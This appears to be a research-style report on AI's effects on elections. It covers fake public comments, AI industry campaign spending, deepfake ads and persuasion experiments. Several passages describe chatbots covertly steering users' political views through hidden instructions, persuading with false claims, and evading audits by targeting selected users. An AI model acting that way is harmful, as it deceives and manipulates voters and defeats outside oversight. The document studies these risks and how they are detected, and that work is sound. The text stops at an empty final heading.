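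So legislators' offices mostly treated machine-written letters as real ones, even though the model used is now very old. But the experiment measured only replies, which take an office little effort, and not whether such mail ever changed a legislator's vote. Using an LLM to write a letter is not a violation in itself. A citizen who finds writing difficult may use one to express a view she really holds, which helps free supply. A letter breaks the norm when the constituent does not exist or never agreed to the message.

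Public agencies are more exposed because the law often obliges them to accept comments from anyone. Forgers have exploited this without AI. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017, during its review of internet regulation, were fake. Many repeated the same text, which helped investigators find them, but an LLM can word each comment differently. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, submitted 1,001 comments written by a language model on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid health program. They made up more than half of all the comments the government received, and readers he tested could not distinguish them from human ones. He then told the agency and withdrew them.

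In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing them. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2026 that the emails had come through a company that sells AI-assisted advocacy campaigns. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, some said they had not written to it. The emails' effect on the vote is uncertain because gas companies and local officials were also lobbying hard, and some of the emails surely came from people who opposed the rules.

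### The AI industry's money

AI companies also influence who runs and what candidates talk about through campaign spending, which a company in any industry could do without using AI. AI-made attack ads are a separate matter and belong with deepfakes. In the United States, the companies usually spend through a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

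Two rival networks dominated AI-focused political spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has support from Anthropic. Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that none of it go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Elon Musk, whose companies include an AI developer, gave over $400 million, far more than either network, but his donations served many causes besides AI.

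By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running for the Democratic nomination in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent more than that to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not remove the issue. In the general election, the networks mostly avoided close contests. Leading the Future spent the most on supporting a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, between $4.1 million and $4.8 million depending on the count, and she lost.

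*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by the cryptocurrency and AI industries lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. These losses are poor evidence that money makes no difference, because most of the money in those races came from crypto and Democrats won most of them in a bad year for Republicans. The side favoring regulation had one clear success in Colorado, where Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican incumbent who lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

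Election results may also not show what the money bought. White argues that most donations to safe seats are meant to win or reward loyalty, and that the crypto industry's power in Congress depends on lawmakers being afraid of it. A legislator who watched the fight over Bores might decide not to write an AI bill, and nobody would know. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that the networks' television and digital ads largely avoided the subject of AI, even though AI was the reason for them.

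Voters also put AI on the agenda through local ballot measures, siding against data centers in 40 of 41, according to Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. In the same article, a Republican pollster says AI came last, at 1 percent, among the reasons people gave for their vote. The spending was lawful, both camps had plenty of money, and candidates who opposed each camp won seats, so on the evidence so far it did not violate free supply. The spending would be more worrying if the companies stopped disagreeing with each other.

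### Protecting candidates and the signals they rely on

Laws against intimate deepfakes are the most popular defense and have a poor record. Agora Digitale Transformation's study found that countries with such laws were no less exposed, and attributed this to differences in prosecution, removal and spending on enforcement. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examined the American Take It Down Act and the closure of MrDeepFakes, a large site for such material. It used the volume of other content on three similar sites to estimate how many sexual deepfakes would have appeared there without either event, and concluded that production had withstood both. Seizing websites helps particular victims. In September 2026 the Manhattan District Attorney's office took over 12 domains, eight of which had exposed 19 of the European politicians. But more than a month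 after an earlier seizure, Google's index still held 47 records from the seized site.

An EU ban on AI systems designed to make such images applies from 2 December 2026. Denmark protects a person's voice and appearance as intellectual property, which addresses a similar gap, as *The EU must mainstream gender in AI policy* (Henkemeier and Goodger, 2026) explains. Both measures are too new to judge. Closing the commercial apps would stop casual abusers, but not a campaign or a foreign agency with its own software. Parties could pay for lawyers and takedown requests so that first-time candidates don't have to.

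The best defense for polls is for pollsters to choose the respondents instead of letting volunteers sign up. An attacker can open accounts on an open panel but can't easily arrange to be selected for a letter or call. For this reason, Westwood thinks polls that draw respondents from lists of home addresses or random phone numbers are probably immune. In-person interviews are safer still. Pollsters have used both methods for decades and could return to them before any election, but they are slow and expensive, so cheap online polls will continue. Newspapers and debate organizers could refuse to rely on open-panel polls. Detection tests are a useful second barrier if researchers keep changing them.

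Identity checks would also stop invented commenters, but with greater drawbacks. An agency that demands an official ID learns the name and address of everyone who objects to its plans, and a government could use that list to find its critics. Employees who comment on their own industry, or immigrants unsure of their status, may stay silent. An agency can do better by calling a random sample of commenters, as the staff in California did, and by weighing the arguments instead of counting the emails. Such calls have already exposed forgeries, but they depend on an honest agency, since one that likes the forged result has no reason to check.

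Citizens' assemblies avoid the problem of invented people because officials select residents by lot and the members meet in person to hear evidence and make recommendations. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens to consider its abortion ban, which led to a 2018 referendum where two-thirds of voters approved repeal. A government can set up an assembly well before an election, but it also chooses the question and can ignore the recommendations. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals unfiltered, then dropped or weakened many of them. Members can also ask a chatbot for advice between meetings, so slanted information can still reach them.

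## How far AI can change voters' minds

Voters can have a full list of candidates and still not choose freely if someone has shaped their opinions by hiding or inventing facts. The third link, free demand, protects people while they make up their minds. AI could break it by feeding voters false information, such as deepfakes, or by persuading them in conversation. Researchers know a good deal about conversation because they can randomly assign people to chat with a persuasive AI model and measure how their opinions change. A chatbot that openly argues a case changes opinions more than campaign advertisements or expert human persuaders do. But arguments that researchers hid in everyday conversations had almost no effect, and nobody has shown that a chatbot changed the result of an election.

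### When persuasion becomes manipulation

Schedler wrote that citizens who vote on "induced preferences" are as constrained as those who choose from a manipulated list of options. He did not say exactly what makes a preference induced. Judging by the violations he listed, such as repression, he seems to have been thinking mainly of voters who never hear the other side. He did not list arguing with voters, and could hardly have done so, because campaigns exist to change minds.

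Theories of democracy treat changes of mind differently. Elster (1986) explains that social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision, assumes that the political process does not change those preferences. The theory therefore offers no way to judge how voters formed their opinions. Deliberative democrats think changing one's mind has value in itself. Sakai quotes John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer, who see democracy as partly about people revising their preferences through informed and respectful dialogue, and also cites critics who warn that such dialogue invites manipulation.

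A polite chatbot that offers evidence looks a lot like the deliberative ideal, so changing voters' minds isn't enough to make it objectionable. A more useful test is whether the influence depends on voters not knowing something about it. A chatbot that openly argues for a candidate with true facts passes this test. One that poses as a neutral assistant while favoring a candidate fails, even if everything it writes is true, because users would read its answers differently if they knew it favored someone. False claims also fail, whether they come from a chatbot or a television ad.

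Omission is harder to judge. Every advocate leaves out the other side's best points. Voters expect this from a campaign and discount what they hear, but they don't expect it from an AI assistant they also use for everyday tasks.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study of persuasion by AI, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), appeared in *Science* in December 2025. In it, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. An effect of 10 points therefore means that opinion moved by 10 points on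 average, not that 10 percent of people changed sides.

Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to supply plenty of facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. None of the other techniques helped as much. Moral reframing (putting a case in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a long conversation in which the persuader mostly listens) both came from research on human persuaders, and both did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.

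Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added only about 1.6 points. Further training after that stage mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of about the same size, but with different further training, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. The researchers also trained a second model to predict how much each reply would shift someone's opinion. They had the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model. A campaign or a foreign agency could do the same on its own computers.

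These gains came with lower accuracy. Across all the conversations, an automated fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professionals, judged 81 percent of the models' claims accurate. Instructing the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts lowered its share from 78 to 62 percent. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot built for maximum persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed, while getting nearly 30 percent of its claims wrong. The errors seem to be a by-product, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make facts up. David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a bot that has to supply enough facts will eventually run out of good ones.

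### Voters in three countries

Opinions about policies are easy to change because many people hold them loosely. Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tried the harder task of changing minds about candidates, and published the results in Nature on the same day. According to a commentary by Vargiu and Nai (2025), *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one candidate, used a respectful, factual tone, and adapted its case to their stated preferences.

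The American experiment involved more than 2,300 people about two months before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward Donald Trump. The same method moved opposition voters by about 10 points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections. The largest shift, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, came in a test on about 500 people in Massachusetts, who discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. A likely reason is that almost every American had a settled view of Trump by 2024, while few people had thought much about psychedelics.

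Moving someone a few points on a scale doesn't necessarily change their vote. Lisa Argyle, a computational social scientist at Purdue University, told Science News that the chatbots mostly changed how warmly people felt about the candidate they opposed, without changing their view of their own candidate. Rand said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in 25 American respondents, and one in 10 in Canada and Poland, named a different choice when asked how they would vote that day. He added that intentions are not votes. About a third of the American effect remained a month later.

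The participants knew that an AI model would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so most of the persuasion in these experiments was open, with the exception of the false claims. Most claims were accurate, but in all three countries the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate ones, even though the researchers had told every model to stay truthful. Rand thinks the models reproduced a pattern in the online text they were trained on.

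### AI against debaters and canvassers

Campaigns already employ people to persuade voters, so AI adds most if it persuades better than they do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text message with either a person or an AI model, and were not told which. A control group had a neutral chat about something other than politics.

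| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers from a fundraising firm | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

To give the debaters every advantage, the researchers let them pick the issues, paid them for about eight hours of research, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them returned for a second round with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They did slightly better, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

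Another experiment measured behavior by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after the chat. The canvassers, from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, increased donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the neutral chat, while the AI model increased them by 21.3 pence. This is weak evidence about elections, because giving away part of a small bonus is easier than changing one's vote.

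Hackenburg and colleagues also surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also vanished. A lasting shift of about 2 points from a single conversation is still remarkable, but most of the change disappeared in less than a year.

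### Many claims, little tailoring

Before these experiments, people worried most about personal tailoring, in which a campaign learns a voter's age, fears and habits and writes a message to fit. Francesco Salvi and colleagues make the case for this worry in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Campaigns could never do much tailoring because somebody had to profile each voter and write each message, but LLMs could do both.

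In the largest test, tailoring messages to each person added little. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about each person's views and background, and trained some of the models on it. This added 0.43 points on average across all the methods, and no method added as much as one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

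The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted success. In the 2025 study, each extra claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The 2026 study offers a direct test of this explanation. Unrestricted AI models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held some of the models to about the debaters' length and speed, those models' claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12, and they only tied with the coached debaters.

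This is strong evidence that AI's advantage comes from volume, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because slowing the models also changed the length and speed of their replies. A person who receives six dense paragraphs in a second may have less time to think of objections.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that participants could barely tell when a conversation partner's claims were inaccurate, and felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. This is the finding that matters most for free demand, because voters who can't detect false claims depend on the chatbot's developer to leave such claims out.

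Studies disagree about whether conversation makes an LLM more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found that an exchange with an LLM was not clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. The second study's much larger sample makes its result more reliable, but a conversation usually contains more words and facts than a short message, which may again explain the advantage.

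Chatbots also seem better at weakening opinions than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether AI models could do either to people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. Conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days but never made them more confident. Lin and colleagues' chatbots also had more success with a candidate's opponents than with supporters. A campaign would therefore gain more by using chatbots to raise doubts among its rival's voters than to rally its own.

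### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in all these experiments had agreed to talk about politics. It would be more troubling if a company quietly instructed its chatbot to steer the political views of users who came for something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot service, with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had used it for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

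One group used an ordinary chatbot. A second used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot for the full eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI. The researchers chose UBI because few Americans have firm opinions on it and because it can come up in talk about jobs, money or AI.

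The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. In a ballot measure for a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation would have moved the vote by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of covert arguments would have moved it by 1 point, too little to distinguish from zero.

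Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to attempt it. It raised UBI in about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers put an economic news story and suggested topics on everyone's home screen. Even then, 40 percent of the group never saw UBI mentioned.

But the rarity of covert arguments explains only part of the result, because they also had little effect on the people who received them. Among those who got at least one, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those whose chats had offered the fewest, yet they were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention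 is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. In conversations where it raised UBI, the covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the covert method, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and the covert one at the end of eight weeks, when some of it may have faded. Velez and colleagues partly address this by looking separately at people whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI within a day of the final survey. The covert effect in that group was larger, at 0.10 standard deviations, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect. The study also doesn't show how long the open conversation's effect would have lasted.

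A determined company could shift opinions more than this experiment did. The researchers used only written instructions and kept them deliberately mild, whereas the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that further training can increase persuasion by up to 51 percent. But Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which opinions should move easily, and they expect smaller effects on divisive subjects or in a major election. They also paid people to use the service at least ten times a week. On balance, their experiment suggests that a company is unlikely to covertly take control of public opinion through everyday chat with the methods they tested.

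### From an experiment to an election margin

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to take part, but in a campaign that is the hard step. Most voters would not spend 14 minutes discussing housing policy with a campaign's chatbot, and those who would are likely to follow politics closely and already have firm opinions.

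Participants in an experiment hear one side and then give an opinion, while voters also see rival advertisements, argue with relatives and read the news. If both campaigns have equally good chatbots, much of the effect could cancel out. One side may still gain if AI companies let their models argue for some positions but not others.

The effects also fade. In the experiments, between a third and two-fifths of the change remained after a month, and 15 percent or less after five to ten months. But a campaign can limit this loss by holding its conversations in the last week before the vote.

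The effect of a real campaign is therefore much smaller than the headline numbers. Political advertising probably shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that LLMs were more persuasive than standard campaign ads in survey experiments with 19,145 participants. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the least. But people can easily ignore a chatbot, while an ad in the middle of a football game is hard to avoid.

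The size of the threat depends on reach multiplied by effect. Suppose a share *r* of voters takes advice from a biased chatbot, and a net share *s* of those people switches from one main candidate to the other. Each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the winning margin changes by twice the number of switchers:

$$\Delta M = 2\,r\,s$$

If 8 percent of voters ask chatbots about an election and a biased chatbot switches a net 4 percent of them, 0.32 percent of all voters change sides and the margin moves by 0.64 points. Surveys of chatbot use, such as the Pew Research Center's, can help estimate the first figure. The 4 percent is an assumption. The closest evidence for it is Rand's figure of one American in 25, which comes from conversations meant only to persuade. The table shows how much the result depends on such choices.

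| Case | Voters reached | Net share who switch | Share of all voters | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed case | 8% | 4% | 0.32% | 0.64 points |
| Only a third of that effect survives to election day | 8% | 1.3% | 0.11% | 0.21 points |
| Rate of switching in Canada and Poland | 8% | 10% | 0.80% | 1.60 points |
| Covert steering of everyone who uses one popular chatbot | 25% | 1% | 0.25% | 0.50 points |

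The last row uses the 1-point estimate from Velez and colleagues and a made-up audience size, a quarter of all voters. Covert steering is weak but could reach every user, including those who never ask about politics, so a tiny effect on all users might matter as much as a larger effect on the few who ask. The true effect could also be zero.

All four cases assume that every biased answer favors the same candidate, and even then none of them would change a comfortable victory. But some elections are much closer. In 2020, Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than 0.64 percentage points each.

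Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* found that politics made up about half a percent of Americans' conversations with Claude, roughly the same share as home furnishing. Only 3 percent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, but political use rose about 20 percent in states with primaries in May 2026. The share of voters who ask about politics could be much higher than the share of conversations. If 0.5 percent of all chats concerned an election and each voter had 50 chats during the campaign, about a fifth of voters would ask at least once. That assumes everyone is equally curious about politics, so the true share is lower.

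Some voters already ask chatbots for such advice, and may act on it. During the 2026 primaries, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles asked Claude how to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from reaching the second round of the mayor's race. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude told her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman, a city council member. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced. The voter had stated her own goal and asked for tactics, so this is hardly manipulation. But in a close race, a chatbot that gives thousands of people the same tactical advice could affect who advances without changing what any of them wants.

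Hackenburg and colleagues noted in 2026 that campaigns and covert influence operations also reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Such conversations are therefore probably happening in real elections, but only experiments have shown that they can persuade people. Some argue that they could decide an election, but this has not been observed.

### Checks on a biased chatbot

A chatbot can favor one side without anyone intending it, because of the text it learned from or the way its developer trained it later. Someone can also bias it deliberately. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated topics. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's hidden instructions. The insertions were so clumsy that users noticed almost at once, but a more careful operator would be harder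 to catch. Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, asked in Scientific American how anyone could detect a model designed around an antidemocratic ideology.

Regular audits by outsiders are the best answer so far. A chatbot can influence people only through what it writes, as Velez and colleagues point out, so auditors can send it the same questions every week and look for a sudden political turn. They can also ask for the best case for each candidate and compare the answers. The persuasion studies suggest measuring how many claims each side gets, how many are true, and which requests the chatbot refuses. Auditors can do this from ordinary accounts before any election, without the company's consent. The main weakness is that a company could steer only selected users, such as those in a few closely contested states, and give everyone else balanced answers. To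 catch this, auditors need many accounts with realistic locations and histories.

Companies also test their own models. In April 2026, Anthropic published an account of its election safeguards, along with its evaluation method and data so that others could repeat the work. It also said that three outside organizations were reviewing how its models handle political conversations. Internal tests depend on the good faith of the company they are supposed to restrain, so they are more useful when critics can run them too.

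Disclosing hidden instructions is easy and would have exposed a case like Grok's, which is why xAI began publishing Grok's instructions afterward. But a company can publish one set of instructions and use another, and if it changes a model through further training instead, it has no instructions to disclose. Vargiu and Nai therefore want developers to reveal what they trained a model to achieve. Regulators would need the power to inspect training records to check this, and in most countries they won't have it by the next election.

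Telling people that a message comes from AI does little to protect them from being persuaded by it. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment on more than 1,500 Americans in which labeling policy messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, even though most participants believed the labels. A warning that the chatbot is biased may work better. Velez and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a chatbot as politically biased were less open to its arguments. Labels are still worthwhile because voters are entitled to know who is addressing them, even if knowing doesn't make them harder to persuade.

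A law could limit campaign chatbots more directly by requiring them to identify their sponsor or by capping how much they can write at once. The cap has some experimental support, since the AI models lost their edge over coached debaters when the researchers held them to human speed and length, but nobody has tried it in an election. Parties that file accounts and fear fines would probably comply, but a foreign agency with a downloaded model would not, and Anthropic's ban on using Claude for deceptive political campaigns wouldn't stop it either. Voters' dislike of AI outreach may restrain parties before the law does. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, found that people in the United States and Britain judge campaigns more harshly for using AI to contact them.

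Competition among chatbots is the protection closest to Schedler's norm, which requires more than one source of information. A user who distrusts one assistant can ask another. In the covert experiment, people given the biased chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But the differences were small, and they sent about as many messages as the other participants. People are also less likely to switch when an assistant has stored years of their notes and habits. Competition helps little if all the leading models lean the same way because they were trained on similar text. It helps even less in a country where the government decides which chatbots people may use, since the ruling party could then give every citizen the same one.

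## Deepfakes, fake accounts and chatbot answers

Free demand also requires that voters get honest information from sources independent enough to check against one another. AI can undermine this with deepfakes of candidates, with invented people who seem to agree with each other, and with false web pages that end up in chatbots' answers. All of these have turned up in politics, but nobody has shown that any of them changed the result of a national election. Their effect on trust in genuine evidence is harder to measure and may last longer.

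### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks American political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in the 2024 campaign, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). The table tracks the 2026 figures from the group's May release, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, through its September release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and ends with a total published after the election.

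| Count | AI-made ads | Spending | Ads with an AI disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million | 48% |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% |
| To 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% |
| After the election | not given | $187 million | not given |

The last figure comes from Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, who also reports that Republican-affiliated groups made 90 percent of the ads. The $187 million is still less than 2 percent of all campaign advertising, which the tracking firm AdImpact put in October at more than $10 billion. Wesleyan's researchers find the ads through news reports, disclaimers and their own viewing, so they miss AI footage that looks ordinary and carries no label. Labeled ads are easier to find, so the true share with a disclaimer was probably below 27 percent.

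Some of this footage deceives nobody. Campaigns use AI to generate a handshake instead of using stock film, and a Republican ad in New York showed a Tooth Fairy who could no longer afford to pay children. Free demand is at risk when an ad shows a real person doing something they never did.

The best-known example came from the Texas Senate race. Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate, ran an ad in which his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, sits at a desk rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God is nonbinary and creates six genders. He starts with a pen and ends by drawing his own crowned face in crayon on an open Bible. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, writes that the words come from things Talarico had said, but Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, calls the monologue fabricated. Twenty seconds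 in, a notice appears at the bottom of the screen: "Certain video content in this ad was generated with artificial intelligence." It doesn't specify which content, or whether Talarico ever spoke the lines. For viewers who stopped watching before the notice, only the strangeness of the scene suggested that AI was used.

Other ads were easier to mistake for real footage. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes a series in Georgia that showed Senator Jon Ossoff getting beauty treatments. The ads carried no disclosure, which Georgia law does not require. An ad in Michigan put the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed into a fake family photograph with a left-wing podcaster and four women in face veils. It had written and spoken disclaimers, and its sponsor said it was based on El-Sayed's own statements and documented reporting. In Pennsylvania, an AI version of Governor Josh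 Shapiro announced that he had fast-tracked data centers after taking $5 million in contributions. The ad included a disclosure that it was AI-made, but still presented the claim as a confession in his own voice.

The election results are weak evidence of whether the ads worked. Talarico won, and Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Three candidates for an Ohio school board who published AI clips of their opponents saying outrageous things also lost, according to The New York Times' *The age of artificial intelligence political ads is upon us*. But Republicans had a bad year for many reasons, they may have attacked hardest where they were already in trouble, and nobody withheld the ads from a random half of the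 voters. Even a good ad moves very few votes, so the results wouldn't show a small effect in either direction.

In an experiment, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans an invented scandal about a politician as video, audio or text, and the video was about as believable as the other versions. So a deepfake is roughly as dangerous as the well-told lies campaigns could always tell. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky found a more worrying result when they showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to an offense. Viewers who had read and believed a warning that the video was fake still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, expects a similar effect from political ads, and adds that candidates will have less time for their platforms because they will be rebutting fakes.

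The ads may also be aimed at influencers who already like the candidate, as FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* suggests was the case for the AI videos promoting Spencer Pratt in the Los Angeles mayor's race. Such videos can bring in money and followers from across the country, but that support helps little in a city election. This is speculation, but it would explain why campaigns keep paying for ads that don't seem to win votes.

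### The Slovak recording of 2023

Before 2026, people worried about deepfakes in elections usually cited Slovakia. Two days before its parliamentary election of 30 September 2023, a recording spread online in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with the journalist Monika Tódová how to rig the vote, partly by buying votes from the Roma minority. Both denied it, and fact-checkers found signs of AI. A rebuttal was difficult because Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage in the last 48 hours. Robert Fico's party, Smer, then beat Progressive Slovakia by 23 percent to 18, and commentators abroad called the election the first that a deepfake had swung.

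Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik disputed this in *Beyond the deepfake hype* (2024). They found no good evidence that the recording decided the election, and argued that attention to it had distracted from older problems. Slovaks had little trust in their institutions, and prominent politicians had been spreading pro-Russian disinformation for years. A recording of a liberal politician plotting fraud fitted what many of Fico's voters already believed.

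The arithmetic also counts against the popular version. By the formula in the previous section, reversing a five-point margin takes a direct switch by 2.5 percent of all voters. If half the electorate had heard the recording, a generous assumption, one listener in 20 would have had to move from Progressive Slovakia to Smer because of it. A smaller shift could still have mattered, since Fico's coalition ended up with only 79 of the 150 seats. Nobody knows what effect the deepfake had. The case is most useful for what it shows about timing, because a fake released when opponents can't answer has to fool people for only two days.

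### Real recordings dismissed as fake

Deepfakes also help people who have been caught on tape. As the public learns that anyone can forge a recording, a politician can plausibly claim that a genuine one is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the liar's dividend. The politician needs no technology to make the claim, and he benefits most when real deepfakes are common and well publicized, so warnings about deepfakes may help him too.

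Politicians have dismissed apparently authentic recordings and images as AI-made. In 2023 Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then finance minister of the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, claimed that AI had made two recordings in which he appeared to accuse his own party of corruption. Experts consulted by the magazine Rest of World judged one of them authentic and could not determine whether the other was. In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally at Detroit's airport, although thousands of people had been there and several news organizations had filmed them.

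In five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work. Participants learned of a real scandal involving a politician, and some also read a statement in which he called the story misinformation. The denial won back some support when participants read about the scandal, but did little when they could watch the video. However, the experiments took place between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI video. Video has probably become a weaker protection against false denials since then.

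*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported the same worry among experts before the midterms. Ridout thinks some voters will give up and believe nothing. Schedler described damage to free demand that occurs when voters cannot hear the other side. The damage here would be different, because these voters hear everyone but have no way to tell who has evidence. It is unknown how many Americans have reached that point. A more skeptical public also has advantages, since it is usually sensible to doubt an anonymous clip.

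### From botnets to swarms

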